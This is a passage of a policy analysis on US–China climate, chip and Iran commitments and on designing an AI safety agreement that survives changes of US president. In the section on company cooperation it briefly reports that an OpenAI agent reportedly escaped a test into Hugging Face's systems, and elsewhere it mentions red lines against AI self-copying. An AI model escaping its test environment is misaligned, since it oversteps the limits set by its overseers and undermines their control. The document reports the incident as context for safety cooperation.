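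The dates in the top row don't show that China announced its main climate targets before Biden took office. Xi announced the goal of carbon neutrality in September 2020, six weeks before the first American exit took effect, and added the other main targets that December, after Biden had won the election. After nine months of renewed American climate diplomacy, China formally submitted the pledge in late 2021 with those targets unchanged, as Carbon Brief noted.

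Biden's diplomats did win some smaller commitments. Xi told Biden's climate summit in April 2021 that China would start reducing its coal consumption after 2025. That November, in a joint declaration with the United States, China promised a national plan on methane, which it published two years later without numerical targets for cutting emissions. But American membership in the Paris Agreement did not guarantee greater Chinese effort. Chinese authorities approved more than 100 gigawatts of new coal power in each of 2022 and 2023, when the United States was back in the agreement and the two governments were talking for most of that time.

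Xi announced China's 2035 climate targets eight months after Trump ordered the second American exit from the Paris Agreement. He complained that "some country is acting against" the green transition, according to Xinhua's *Xi announces China's 2035 Nationally Determined Contributions to beef up climate response* (2025). CSIS's *Assessing China's New Climate Commitments* interprets the announcement as a reply to Trump, who had just attacked renewable energy at the United Nations. In its formal pledge, China says its climate measures "will not slow", although Xi added that meeting the targets would take "a supportive and open international environment".

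With this pledge, China kept part of a promise it had made jointly with the Biden administration. In November 2023, at Sunnylands in California, both countries said their 2035 pledges would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas. China's did, although the United States had withdrawn by then. China didn't clearly keep the rest of the promise, that the pledges would reflect the aim of holding warming well below 2°C. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which tracks Chinese emissions, thinks the target is consistent with about 3°C of warming.

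The American exit may help explain why the target is so modest. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Carbon Brief that the reasons included weaker global momentum on climate and turbulent geopolitics, as well as China's economic slowdown. However, researchers from Chinese government institutions and leading universities had already recommended cutting energy emissions by about 10 per cent in a study published in January 2025, the month Trump ordered the exit. They must have done most of the work before the order, and people who follow Chinese climate policy believe the study influenced Beijing. The target also requires little extra effort, since Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) projects that existing policies would cut Chinese emissions by 4 to 24 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

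China has built wind and solar power much faster than it pledged. It passed its 2030 target six years early and had 1,680 gigawatts by July 2025. In the first nine months of that year it added 240 gigawatts of solar and 61 of wind, according to Carbon Brief. Solar installations slowed sharply in 2026. Likely reasons are new pricing rules, which an energy consultant had warned would discourage developers, and a grid that was already wasting a growing share of wind and solar output.

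China's coal promise of April 2021 has held up less well. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) points out that China's new plans for 2026–30 say only that coal consumption will "enter a plateau". China also has 204 gigawatts of coal power under construction. This is the best climate example of a Chinese promise that was made at an American president's summit and weakened after his successor withdrew from the Paris Agreement. But severe power shortages in the autumn of 2021 had already made Chinese officials nervous about giving up coal, and the wave of coal plant approvals began while Biden was in office.

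Chinese officials have domestic reasons to keep working on emissions whatever Washington does. Legal Planet's *Trump and Xi Meet in Beijing* (2026) describes rules that the Communist Party and the government issued in April 2026 for grading provincial leaders on climate. A province fails if it misses any one of five binding targets, which include total carbon emissions and coal use, or any three of nine lesser ones. Failure can damage its leaders' careers. China also sells most of the world's solar panels and would like to import less oil, a supply that became less secure when the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the strait of Hormuz. During the disruption, Chinese drivers switched to electric vehicles faster than expected, and carbon dioxide emissions fell 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop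 since Covid*.

### What happened to the joint climate work

The two governments' joint work has fared much worse. They launched a climate working group by video on 12 January 2024 to carry out the agreement Biden and Xi had reached at Woodside, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. launch climate action working group* (2024). The group was to deal with methane, the energy transition, recycling and cooperation between provinces and states. *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (Gao and Gao, 2024) reports that it held its second meeting in Beijing that September, where officials discussed their 2035 pledges. There seems to be no public record of a third meeting. Climate was not on the agenda when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026.

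Chinese distrust of American promises can hardly explain the lapse in talks, since the American side no longer wanted them. China itself suspended climate talks for three months in 2022, but it did so to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

In an unusually direct official opinion, China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, said in NewsChina's *Partners in Action (II)* that the second American exit from the Paris Agreement was probably temporary and that the United States would "eventually come back". He admitted that the exit would hurt work between the two governments, but said cooperation with California was going well and that universities and local governments could continue. If Liu meant it, at least one senior official expects American elections to revive commitments as well as end them, though his role as envoy gave him good reason to sound hopeful.

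China has also found other partners. It issued a joint climate statement with the European Union in July 2025, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2025). A new working group with France first met in Beijing on 20 May 2026, the week after Trump's visit, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026).

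### Chips that Beijing did not want its companies to buy

In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips, which it had designed for China. Washington stopped the sales that month and allowed them again in July. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth. The company's finance chief said that large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

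On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the American reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia model made for China.

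China's response to the H200, a far more powerful chip, was more mixed. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told shipping agents the H200 was not permitted. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved the purchase of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly by big internet companies. Nvidia said in late February that it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

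Chinese officials could have had three motives for this, and each should have led to somewhat different behaviour.

Chinese companies that fear another American reversal have a strong reason to buy chips quickly, because delivered chips keep working whatever Washington does next. Chinese internet companies stocked up on H20s for this reason in early 2025. The danger of reversal is greater for software. Engineers who spend years writing programs for Nvidia's chips cannot easily move them to Huawei's, so their work is largely wasted if sales stop. An official worried about that would want companies to start learning to use Chinese chips, but would have little reason to forbid them to buy American ones as well.

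Security concerns could explain the questions about tracking and the advice to keep the H20 out of government work. The suspicion was reasonable, because American politicians had proposed a law in May 2025 that would require exported chips to report their location. But officials who believed Nvidia's chips were dangerous would presumably not have approved several hundred thousand H200s for companies that hold data on most of the Chinese population.

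Industrial policy best explains why China treated the H20 and H200 differently. According to the Financial Times, Chinese regulators had concluded that domestic chips were now about as good as the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China, so every H20 took a sale from a Chinese manufacturer. No Chinese company could yet make chips comparable to the H200 in quantity, and banning it would have held back Chinese AI laboratories. Other measures fit this explanation. In late 2025 officials told data centres built with state money to use only domestic chips, and some local governments offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that did so.

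Pride may have played a part too. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that Washington was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting.

China began spending on its own chip industry well before most of these reversals. The state set up a semiconductor investment fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, then added a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion, about $48 billion, in May 2024. The first fund predates every American chip restriction discussed here, so fear of those restrictions cannot have started the policy, though it may well have led China to spend more. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American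 parts, and the company had to stop most of its business within weeks. Trump lifted the ban that July after Xi appealed to him. Chinese officials learned from the ZTE case that an American decision could close a large company, and that a president could reverse such a decision as a favour.

Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators now mostly argue that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. By that argument, self-sufficiency is a response to American hostility, whether or not the hostility is predictable, so China would want its own chips even if Washington promised to keep restrictions at their present level for thirty years.

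### Iran after 2018

China stayed in the Iran nuclear agreement after Trump left it and met most of its obligations, which were limited. China's main task was work on the Arak reactor, where Britain replaced the United States as its partner. Washington exempted the project from sanctions until mid-2020. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, China and Russia declared the move legally invalid.

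Trade is more revealing, because the American sanctions threatened any foreign company that did business with Iran. Total, the French oil company, gave up its share of a $4.8 billion gas project at South Pars in 2018. China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a state company, took over the share but quickly suspended its investment, and Iran announced in October 2019 that CNPC had left the project. Recorded trade between China and Iran fell from about $37 billion in 2017 to under $15 billion in 2020.

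China's purchases of Iranian oil, by contrast, eventually grew. China bought roughly 620,000 barrels a day in 2017, the year before Trump left the agreement. Its state companies largely stopped buying in 2019, after Washington withdrew a temporary exemption, and Chinese customs have recorded no Iranian crude since 2022. But small private refineries, mostly in Shandong, kept buying it at a discount, often labelled as coming from other countries, such as Malaysia. Kpler, which tracks shipping, estimates that China imported about 1.38 million barrels a day of Iranian oil in 2025, more than twice the 2017 level.

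CNPC abandoned South Pars, a project that would have tied up billions for decades, while private refiners bought oil they could use within weeks and stop buying at any time. Sunk costs would predict this pattern, but the companies were avoiding American punishment. CNPC had business around the world that sanctions could destroy, whereas a small refinery in Shandong had little for Washington to seize. Even a company that trusted every future American president to keep his word would have left South Pars, because Trump was plainly going to carry out his threat.

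### Whether a broken promise in one field lowers trust in another

None of these cases shows whether an American exit from a climate or nuclear agreement makes China more reluctant to sign an agreement on AI. Political scientists have studied the general question and reached different conclusions.

Schmidt found that countries sign fewer treaties with a partner that has left one, using UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. He identified 572 cases in which one country left a treaty while others stayed, and studied the 222 in which that country was the first to leave. For each, he compared the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty, matched on their trade, power and earlier cooperation with the country that left. Before the exit, both groups had been joining treaties with that country at about the same rate. For a typical treaty with 25 members,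 the drop of 7 to 8 per cent after the exit amounts to 29 fewer ratifications over seven years than the 368 expected.

Schmidt also found that when a country left an economic or security treaty, the remaining members became noticeably less willing to join environmental and human rights treaties with it. Leaving an environmental or human rights treaty had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation. He suggests this is because breaking a trade or military promise hurts particular partners directly, while the harm from abandoning an environmental one is spread over everybody.

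On this evidence, the American exits from the Paris Agreement should have little effect on China's willingness to sign an agreement on AI and security. The Iran exit should matter more, but Schmidt's data are a poor guide to it. The Iran agreement was a political commitment, not a ratified treaty, and only nine of his 222 cases involved security treaties. He also left out treaties between two countries, because the records seldom show which country ended them.

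The damage was about as large even when the country that left had since changed its leader, so a president elected in 2028 might inherit some of the distrust that Trump caused. France's experience is slightly more encouraging. Its NATO partners joined fewer treaties with it after Charles de Gaulle pulled out of an agreement on allied forces in 1966, but cooperation was back to its earlier level by 1972, two years after his death.

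In *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (2022), Rachel Myrick tested whether polarisation alone, without a visible exit, damages America's reputation abroad. In October 2018 she randomly divided about 2,000 British adults into three groups. One read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and the third read nothing. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

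People who had read about policy disagreement were 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable future partner. They were also less keen on new agreements with it. Their belief that it would defend Britain barely changed, and reading about mutual dislike had no clear effect on any answers. The effects were small, about a fifth of a point on the scale, but British opinions of the United States are long-standing and fairly settled. *Featured Graduate Student Research* reports similar results from Myrick's experiment with 150 members of the British Parliament.

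Britain is an ally, and China may react differently. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, by Myrick and Chen Wang, a political scientist at the University of Idaho, reports an experiment conducted in March 2022 on 2,046 adults in mainland China. Half of them read an illustrated text about American polarisation, adapted from People's Daily, which included an account of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The rest read nothing. The text persuaded people that the American parties seldom agree, but it did not change how strong they expected the United States to be, how assertive they thought it would be towards China, or how assertive they wanted China to be in return.

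Both groups were also about equally sure of their predictions, at 75 to 80 out of 100. This fits poorly with Da Wei's argument that American polarisation makes policy towards China unpredictable, since respondents who had just been reminded of the polarisation felt no less able to predict American policy. But the main questions were about strength and assertiveness, and none was about whether Washington keeps its agreements. The respondents were also ordinary internet users, better educated and more urban than most Chinese people, and had no part in making policy.

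In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer doubts that reputations form as easily as politicians think. He argues that people explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character, and behaviour they like by its circumstances. When an enemy backs down, for example, observers attribute this to the pressure it was under, not to weakness. He tested this on records from three European crises between 1905 and 1911. Mercer was writing about resolve, but his reasoning suggests that a country can more easily get a bad reputation by breaking promises. Chinese officials disliked the American exit from the Iran agreement, so on his theory they would be inclined to blame it on American character.

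Daryl Press, the more thorough sceptic, concludes in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge an opponent's threats by its present power and interests and largely ignore its record. He used government documents to study crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin and let each deadline pass, yet American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously because Soviet power was growing. A Chinese official who thought this way would hardly care about the American reversals on the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. The official would ask what the next president stood to gain by keeping an AI agreement, and what China could do if the president broke it.

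Press studied threats made in crises, which leaders must judge within days. A ten-year promise is harder to judge from present interests, because those interests may change when the president does. His argument is therefore more persuasive for something like the incident channel, whose value to both sides is easy to see, than for a long limit on AI training.

Of these studies, only Myrick and Wang's experiment sampled Chinese respondents, and none of the researchers questioned Chinese officials. Mercer's and Press's cases are European, Soviet and American. Schmidt's records cover governments in general, and his averages do not show how China reacted. Myrick and Wang do cite earlier research which found that Chinese leaders tended to wait and see when the intentions of new leaders in the United States, Japan and Taiwan were unclear.

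### How much of this was about American reliability

China would benefit from its investment in clean energy and domestic chips under any American president. That investment is therefore weak evidence of what China would put into a joint agreement on AI, where much of the benefit would depend on the United States doing its part. American unreliability may even have led China to spend more on chips, because making its own leaves it less dependent on the United States. In AI, the same unreliability might lead China to spend more on its own safety testing and less on anything that needs American cooperation to work.

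Joint projects shrank because the climate group lost its American members and CNPC left Iran under threat of sanctions. China chose freely when it set a modest 2035 emissions target, weakened its coal goal and discouraged purchases of H20 chips. Doubts about Washington could have influenced all three decisions, but so could slower growth, power shortages and Huawei's interests. No public document shows how much each factor mattered.

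The trade agreement of January 2020 comes closest to a direct test. By then Trump had announced his exit from the Paris climate agreement, left the Iran nuclear agreement and gone ahead with tariffs on China despite a joint statement on settling the trade dispute. China still signed with him, so these reversals had probably not convinced it that his commitments were worthless. Its largest promise was to buy more American goods over two years, paying as it went, so it risked little if he changed his mind again. This is consistent with Chinese caution, but the terms may owe more to Trump's demands over several years that China buy more soybeans and aircraft.

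## Whether an AI agreement can be built to outlast an administration

The trade agreement of January 2020 suggests that an agreement's design can matter as much as the reputation of the government offering it. Negotiators can make it harder for the next president to withdraw, reduce the damage if that happens, or give the work to people the president does not direct. But the designs that would best protect a burdensome agreement are the least likely to be adopted.

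### Making it harder to leave

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Beijing would find that promise much harder to believe than a promise to answer a telephone, but much of their analysis applies to any American pledge. They start from the idea of a costly signal, an action that shows a government is sincere because an insincere government would not want to take it.

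Theories of such signals usually assume that a government's aims stay the same. Patell and Guest point out that these aims can change, partly because the people in charge change, and call this the "type shift" problem. If Trump spent a billion dollars on joint safety research, Beijing would learn something about Trump but very little about the president who takes office in January 2029. To survive a change of president, a commitment has to change what the next president would lose by breaking it.

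Public promises do little to help an AI agreement outlast an administration. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.

**Senate approval** would do more, because it would show that both parties supported the agreement. On 10 November 2026 Democrats looked likely to finish with 56 Senate seats, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2026 Election by the Numbers*. If they do, and all 100 senators vote, a treaty will need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it.

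Those Republicans may be easier to find than expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After the Midterms, Trump Still Holds the Reins on Foreign Policy* says most Republicans in Congress will stand with Trump on foreign policy because they hold safe seats and fear primary challengers. If Trump sent the Senate an AI treaty, Democratic votes might be harder to win. In *What the New Democratic Congress Can (and Can’t) Do on Foreign Policy*, Acton, Baer and colleagues (2026) expect Chris Coons to chair the Foreign Relations Committee, which considers treaties first. Coons has warned Trump to remember who Xi is before signing any deals.

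In September 2022 the Senate approved an agreement that includes China, voting 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment phases down a group of coolants that warm the climate. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, and it helped that American manufacturers wanted to sell the replacements. AI companies might support a treaty that made Chinese competitors follow the same testing rules, but they would be much less enthusiastic about limits on their own training. Senate approval before January 2029 is therefore very unlikely, especially for limits on training, which need it most.

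**A statute** needs fewer votes. Senate Democrats plan to keep the filibuster, so most bills will in practice need 60 votes, and Democrats would need about four Republicans to reach that. They would also need Trump's signature, since Congress has overridden only two vetoes on foreign policy in forty years. A law that promised China anything would probably fail.

A domestic law that happened to support an agreement has a better chance. Arthur Nelson, who wrote the passage on AI in Acton and colleagues' article, expects a serious debate on national AI regulation in the new Congress. States have been passing their own safety laws, which puts pressure on the industry's supporters to accept a stronger national standard. If that standard required companies to report serious incidents, a later president could not repeal the requirement alone, and American officials would still have incident reports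 to share with China. The law would not need to mention China, which would make it easier to pass but would leave the president free to stop sharing the reports.

Neither a treaty nor a statute would reassure people in Beijing who think both parties will keep restricting China. Nelson says the new Congress may have a little more room to strengthen controls on chip sales. Members could also add their own restrictions to any AI bill.

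**Having other countries as parties** did not stop Trump from leaving the Paris Agreement or the Iran nuclear deal. The remaining parties can keep an agreement going without the United States, but a limit on AI training that still applied to China and no longer applied to American laboratories would be very bad for Beijing. China would need the right to suspend its own obligations if Washington left. Other countries could be more useful as hosts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a 2025 conference in Singapore that produced a list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries.

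The new Congress has little influence over whether other governments join, because presidents conduct negotiations. Trump's officials have been unenthusiastic about negotiating. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

Patell and Guest's most inventive suggestion is **escrow**. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Whichever president broke the promise would bear the loss, so the design directly addresses changes of administration.

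The right number of chips is hard to choose. Congress would object to a deposit large enough to hurt, while a smaller one might look trivial beside what a government could gain from very powerful AI. A sufficiently powerful country might also take the chips back by force. Chips also lose value within a few years, so Washington would have to keep adding new ones. Patell and Guest acknowledge that escrow is far outside ordinary security policy, and nothing in the politics of 2026 suggests that either government would accept it.

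### Making an early end less harmful

China needs less confidence in the next president if it never has much to lose at any one time. In the earlier investment example, China gave up 40 at signing in return for 10 a year. It could instead give up 7.55 a year for six years, which adds up to the same amount after discounting. The table shows China's net gain or loss if the two governments signed in January 2027 and a new president cancelled two years later.

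| How China pays | Paid by January 2029 | Received by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at signing, for 10 a year | 40 | 19.5 | −20.5 |
| 10 a year for four years, with each payment adding 2.5 to the yearly benefit | 19.5 | 7.25 | −12.25 |
| 7.55 a year, for 10 a year | 14.7 | 19.5 | +4.8 |

Splitting the cost into four payments reduces the loss but does not remove it, because each payment still takes years to earn back. The loss disappears only if each year's payment buys that year's benefit. China would then gain from signing even if it knew that the next president would cancel the agreement.

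An agreement on testing advanced models could come fairly close to this. Suppose it had four stages, and each continued only if both governments renewed it every six months:

| Stage | What both governments do | What China could not recover if Washington stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Name technical contacts, define an incident and hold a practice alert | Some staff time |
| Late 2027 | Exchange published testing methods, try them on their own models and swap results on the same day | Whatever the results revealed about its models |
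| 2028 | Let the other side's experts watch a test of one model, on the host's computers | Whatever the visitors learned |
| Late 2029, if the new president has renewed the earlier stages | Delay the release of any model that fails an agreed test, for up to 90 days | Up to 90 days for each delayed model |

The plan's first steps resemble what Chinese experts have proposed. Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a more formal crisis channel, and suggests a joint technical group that meets regularly. The practice alert would matter because existing lines are slow and political. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that the military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy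 in Belgrade in 1999. The AI contacts would need authority to answer without first asking their leaders.

In the second stage, the governments would have to agree on what to leave out of their discussions. Singer thinks they could discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, but should not explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data or share specialised knowledge of biology. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably stop at this stage, since they want a modest exchange of good practice without negotiations.

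The release delays come last because they would be the largest sacrifice for China. By late 2029 Beijing would also have seen the new president renew the earlier stages at least once. Patell and Guest note that continuing diplomacy helps with the type shift problem because it keeps providing new evidence of a government's aims.

Same-day exchanges also help with the complaint that Washington adds new restrictions after friendly summits. If the Commerce Department issued another chip rule, China could skip the next exchange and would have given up nothing in advance. But either government could also interrupt safety work over an unrelated quarrel. The two governments should at least agree to keep the incident contacts open during disputes, though China's record with military hotlines gives reason to doubt that the contacts would stay open.

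Short terms also have drawbacks. The latest extension of the trade truce lasts only two months, the Associated Press reported, and nobody would build inspection equipment for an agreement that short. Every renewal also gives opponents a chance to block it, as the history of the science and technology agreement shows.

Some benefits of an agreement last even if it ends, because a later president cannot take back knowledge the United States has already shared. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from accidental use, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

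The Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers a rough test for sharing AI safety techniques in the same way: if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. But neither government has to use what it receives, and some techniques improve capability by much more than 2 per cent.

Small steps cannot protect China from every risk. A spy could learn something valuable in a single visit, however short the agreement. China would also lose more than two years if it renewed a 90-day pause eight times, although it could have stopped at any renewal. The design therefore works well for warnings and testing but poorly for a long limit on training.

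### Work that a president does not run

Unofficial talks may have helped produce the nuclear statement of November 2024. R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official, says in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that around 2020 serious defence officials in both capitals suspected the other side of putting AI on or near the nuclear button, even though the AI of the time was unreliable. According to Edelman, unofficial discussions of what the technology could do helped correct such fears and prepared the ground for diplomats, and people outside government sustained the effort "across administrations of both political parties".

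If Edelman is right, work on the statement survived a change of president before there was any official commitment. He thinks the same method could work for other new technologies. But Brookings helps run the unofficial AI talks with Tsinghua University, and his account has no comparison case, so the two governments might have made such an undemanding statement anyway. Two presidents still had to approve it, so unofficial talks could prepare a commitment but not make one.

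Those talks have lasted partly because a new president could not end them by cutting a budget. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for them, according to China Focus. Scientists have their own series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human help. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have co-authored more papers with researchers in China than in any other foreign country.

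Independence from government can limit an institute's influence on policy. China Focus points out that the joint glossary of AI terms produced by Brookings and Tsinghua is more precise than anything the American government has written, but there is no procedure for adding its definitions to official American standards. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Americans wonder whether they are hearing independent views. Governments can also obstruct these contacts. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that they need to be able to talk without worrying that it will make later travel harder.

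Technical staff inside government could also provide some continuity. Bessent will probably leave office with Trump, while career specialists usually stay. If a technical agency handled the routine work, the next administration would have people who already knew their Chinese counterparts. However, a president may be able to change what an office does for China without closing it, as happened with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

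Companies can keep testing models and reporting problems whoever is president, but competition may lead them to stop. They can also help each other without a treaty. Xiao describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. This cooperation was accidental and depended on Z.ai having already released the model publicly.

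**State laws** are better protected from a change of president. Acton and colleagues report that California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws, and that Congress voted down a Trump-backed attempt to override such laws. California's law of September 2025 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. A new president cannot revoke that requirement, although Congress could override it.

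But the Constitution forbids a state to make an agreement with a foreign government without the consent of Congress, so California could not bind itself to send its reports to Beijing. States led by both parties also restrict Chinese technology. Republican-led Texas and Democratic-led New York banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. State laws can make American companies' safety practices last longer without making American policy friendlier to China.

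### Chips in exchange for safety measures

The most ambitious proposal would give China easier access to advanced chips in return for stronger safety measures. Either government could stop honouring its side of the deal. Washington could refuse the next chip licence within days, and China could stop testing its models or drop its new safety rules.

Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, says Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He also thinks managing the most extreme risks is in both countries' interest, and notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them. If he is right, Washington may not need to offer China anything in return for safety work that China already has reason to do.

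Domino Theory, a news site, collected other arguments in May 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, believes China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up, and he wants any dialogue paired with tighter controls. The AI company Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly. On this view, the chips could increase the danger that the safety measures were meant to reduce.

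Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the best-known case for compromising on export controls in return for an AI safety agreement with China, like those the United States and the Soviet Union reached on nuclear weapons. He told The Wire China that Washington should be willing to compromise because the controls have not stopped China from creating powerful AI. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group adds that tighter controls could antagonise China and make technical talks harder.

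A stronger argument for the trade than the alleged failure of the controls is that easier access to chips might persuade Chinese officials to accept burdensome measures that they would not accept in return for a hotline. They complain about new restrictions much more often than about American elections. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. A concession on chips would also be convincing evidence against this.

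The trade could also proceed in stages, so that neither side delivers far ahead of the other. Suppose Washington licensed 20,000 H200 chips every quarter, each time after Chinese laboratories had completed an agreed set of tests. If a new president ended the arrangement after a year, China would keep 80,000 chips and the United States would have received a year of test results.

But this protects China better than the United States. Eighty thousand chips would be enough to train a powerful model and would keep working for years, while the tests could stop at once. Washington could protect itself by keeping the chips in data centres abroad and renting Chinese companies access that it could cut off. China would then have to rely on every future president not to cut it off. The United States chose to restrict such rentals in November 2026.

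The remaining obstacles are political. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A law that tightened the controls could end the trade whoever was president. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips Washington was willing to sell, so it might offer less for them than Mallaby hopes. A small trial might be worthwhile if China offered tests it would not otherwise allow. A large trade would be a poor foundation for a lasting agreement because it would depend on export controls, the part of American policy that has changed most often.

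### Whether an agreement should last

Voters are entitled to change foreign policy. Democrats won Congress in November 2026 partly by promising to end the war with Iran and limit tariffs, and few of their supporters would have wanted Trump to make either policy permanent. Likewise, a president who agreed to limit American AI laboratories shortly before leaving office would be making an important economic decision for people who might just have voted against it.

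This objection is much weaker when senators of both parties have approved an agreement, or when Congress can repeal the law behind it. A notice period is a reasonable compromise. If a new president had to wait a year before leaving the agreement, voters would still get the change they wanted, and China would have time to adjust.

AI also changes quickly enough to make a fixed agreement useless or harmful. A computing threshold like the one in Biden's order, if written in 2027, might miss dangerous models by 2030, because better methods produce the same abilities with less computing. Singer notes that tests for AI are mostly unstandardised and that models change after release. Patell and Guest raise a more worrying possibility, that a technique for permanently building principles into AI systems could also make badly chosen or malicious principles permanent.

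Governments can reduce the problem by fixing the procedure and letting the technical terms change. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers, without asking their legislatures to approve each change. An AI agreement could likewise fix the duties to meet, report incidents and give notice, and leave the choice of tests to Xiao's technical group. But neither Congress nor the Chinese leadership would be likely to let that group decide anything that seriously limited its own country's laboratories.

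The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises Americans to talk to China but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* bases this warning on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the other members had spent years planning their fleets around the limits when Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street considers AI even harder to check because it has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage. The institute supports crisis channels and voluntary norms, but fears that talks will drift towards limits that only honest countries obey.

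That is a serious warning about unverified limits on AI, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about Washington. The history supports it less well. Japan had to give two years' notice, so the naval limits lasted until the end of 1936, and the US Navy had not even built all the ships the treaty allowed. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so signing required little further sacrifice. Computing power is a rough equivalent of tonnage for AI, and the Commerce Department already uses it to decide which chips need a licence. It is a poor guide to what a model can do, but tonnage was also an imperfect guide to how well a ship could fight.

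R Street's advice suits the exchange of testing methods, which needs no signature, but it suits the incident channel less well. The Cold War hotline, which R Street praises, began with a signed memorandum. A similar short memorandum for AI could state who answers an alert, how quickly, and that the line stays open during disputes. It would not limit any American laboratory, and it would give the next president's staff written instructions for running the channel.
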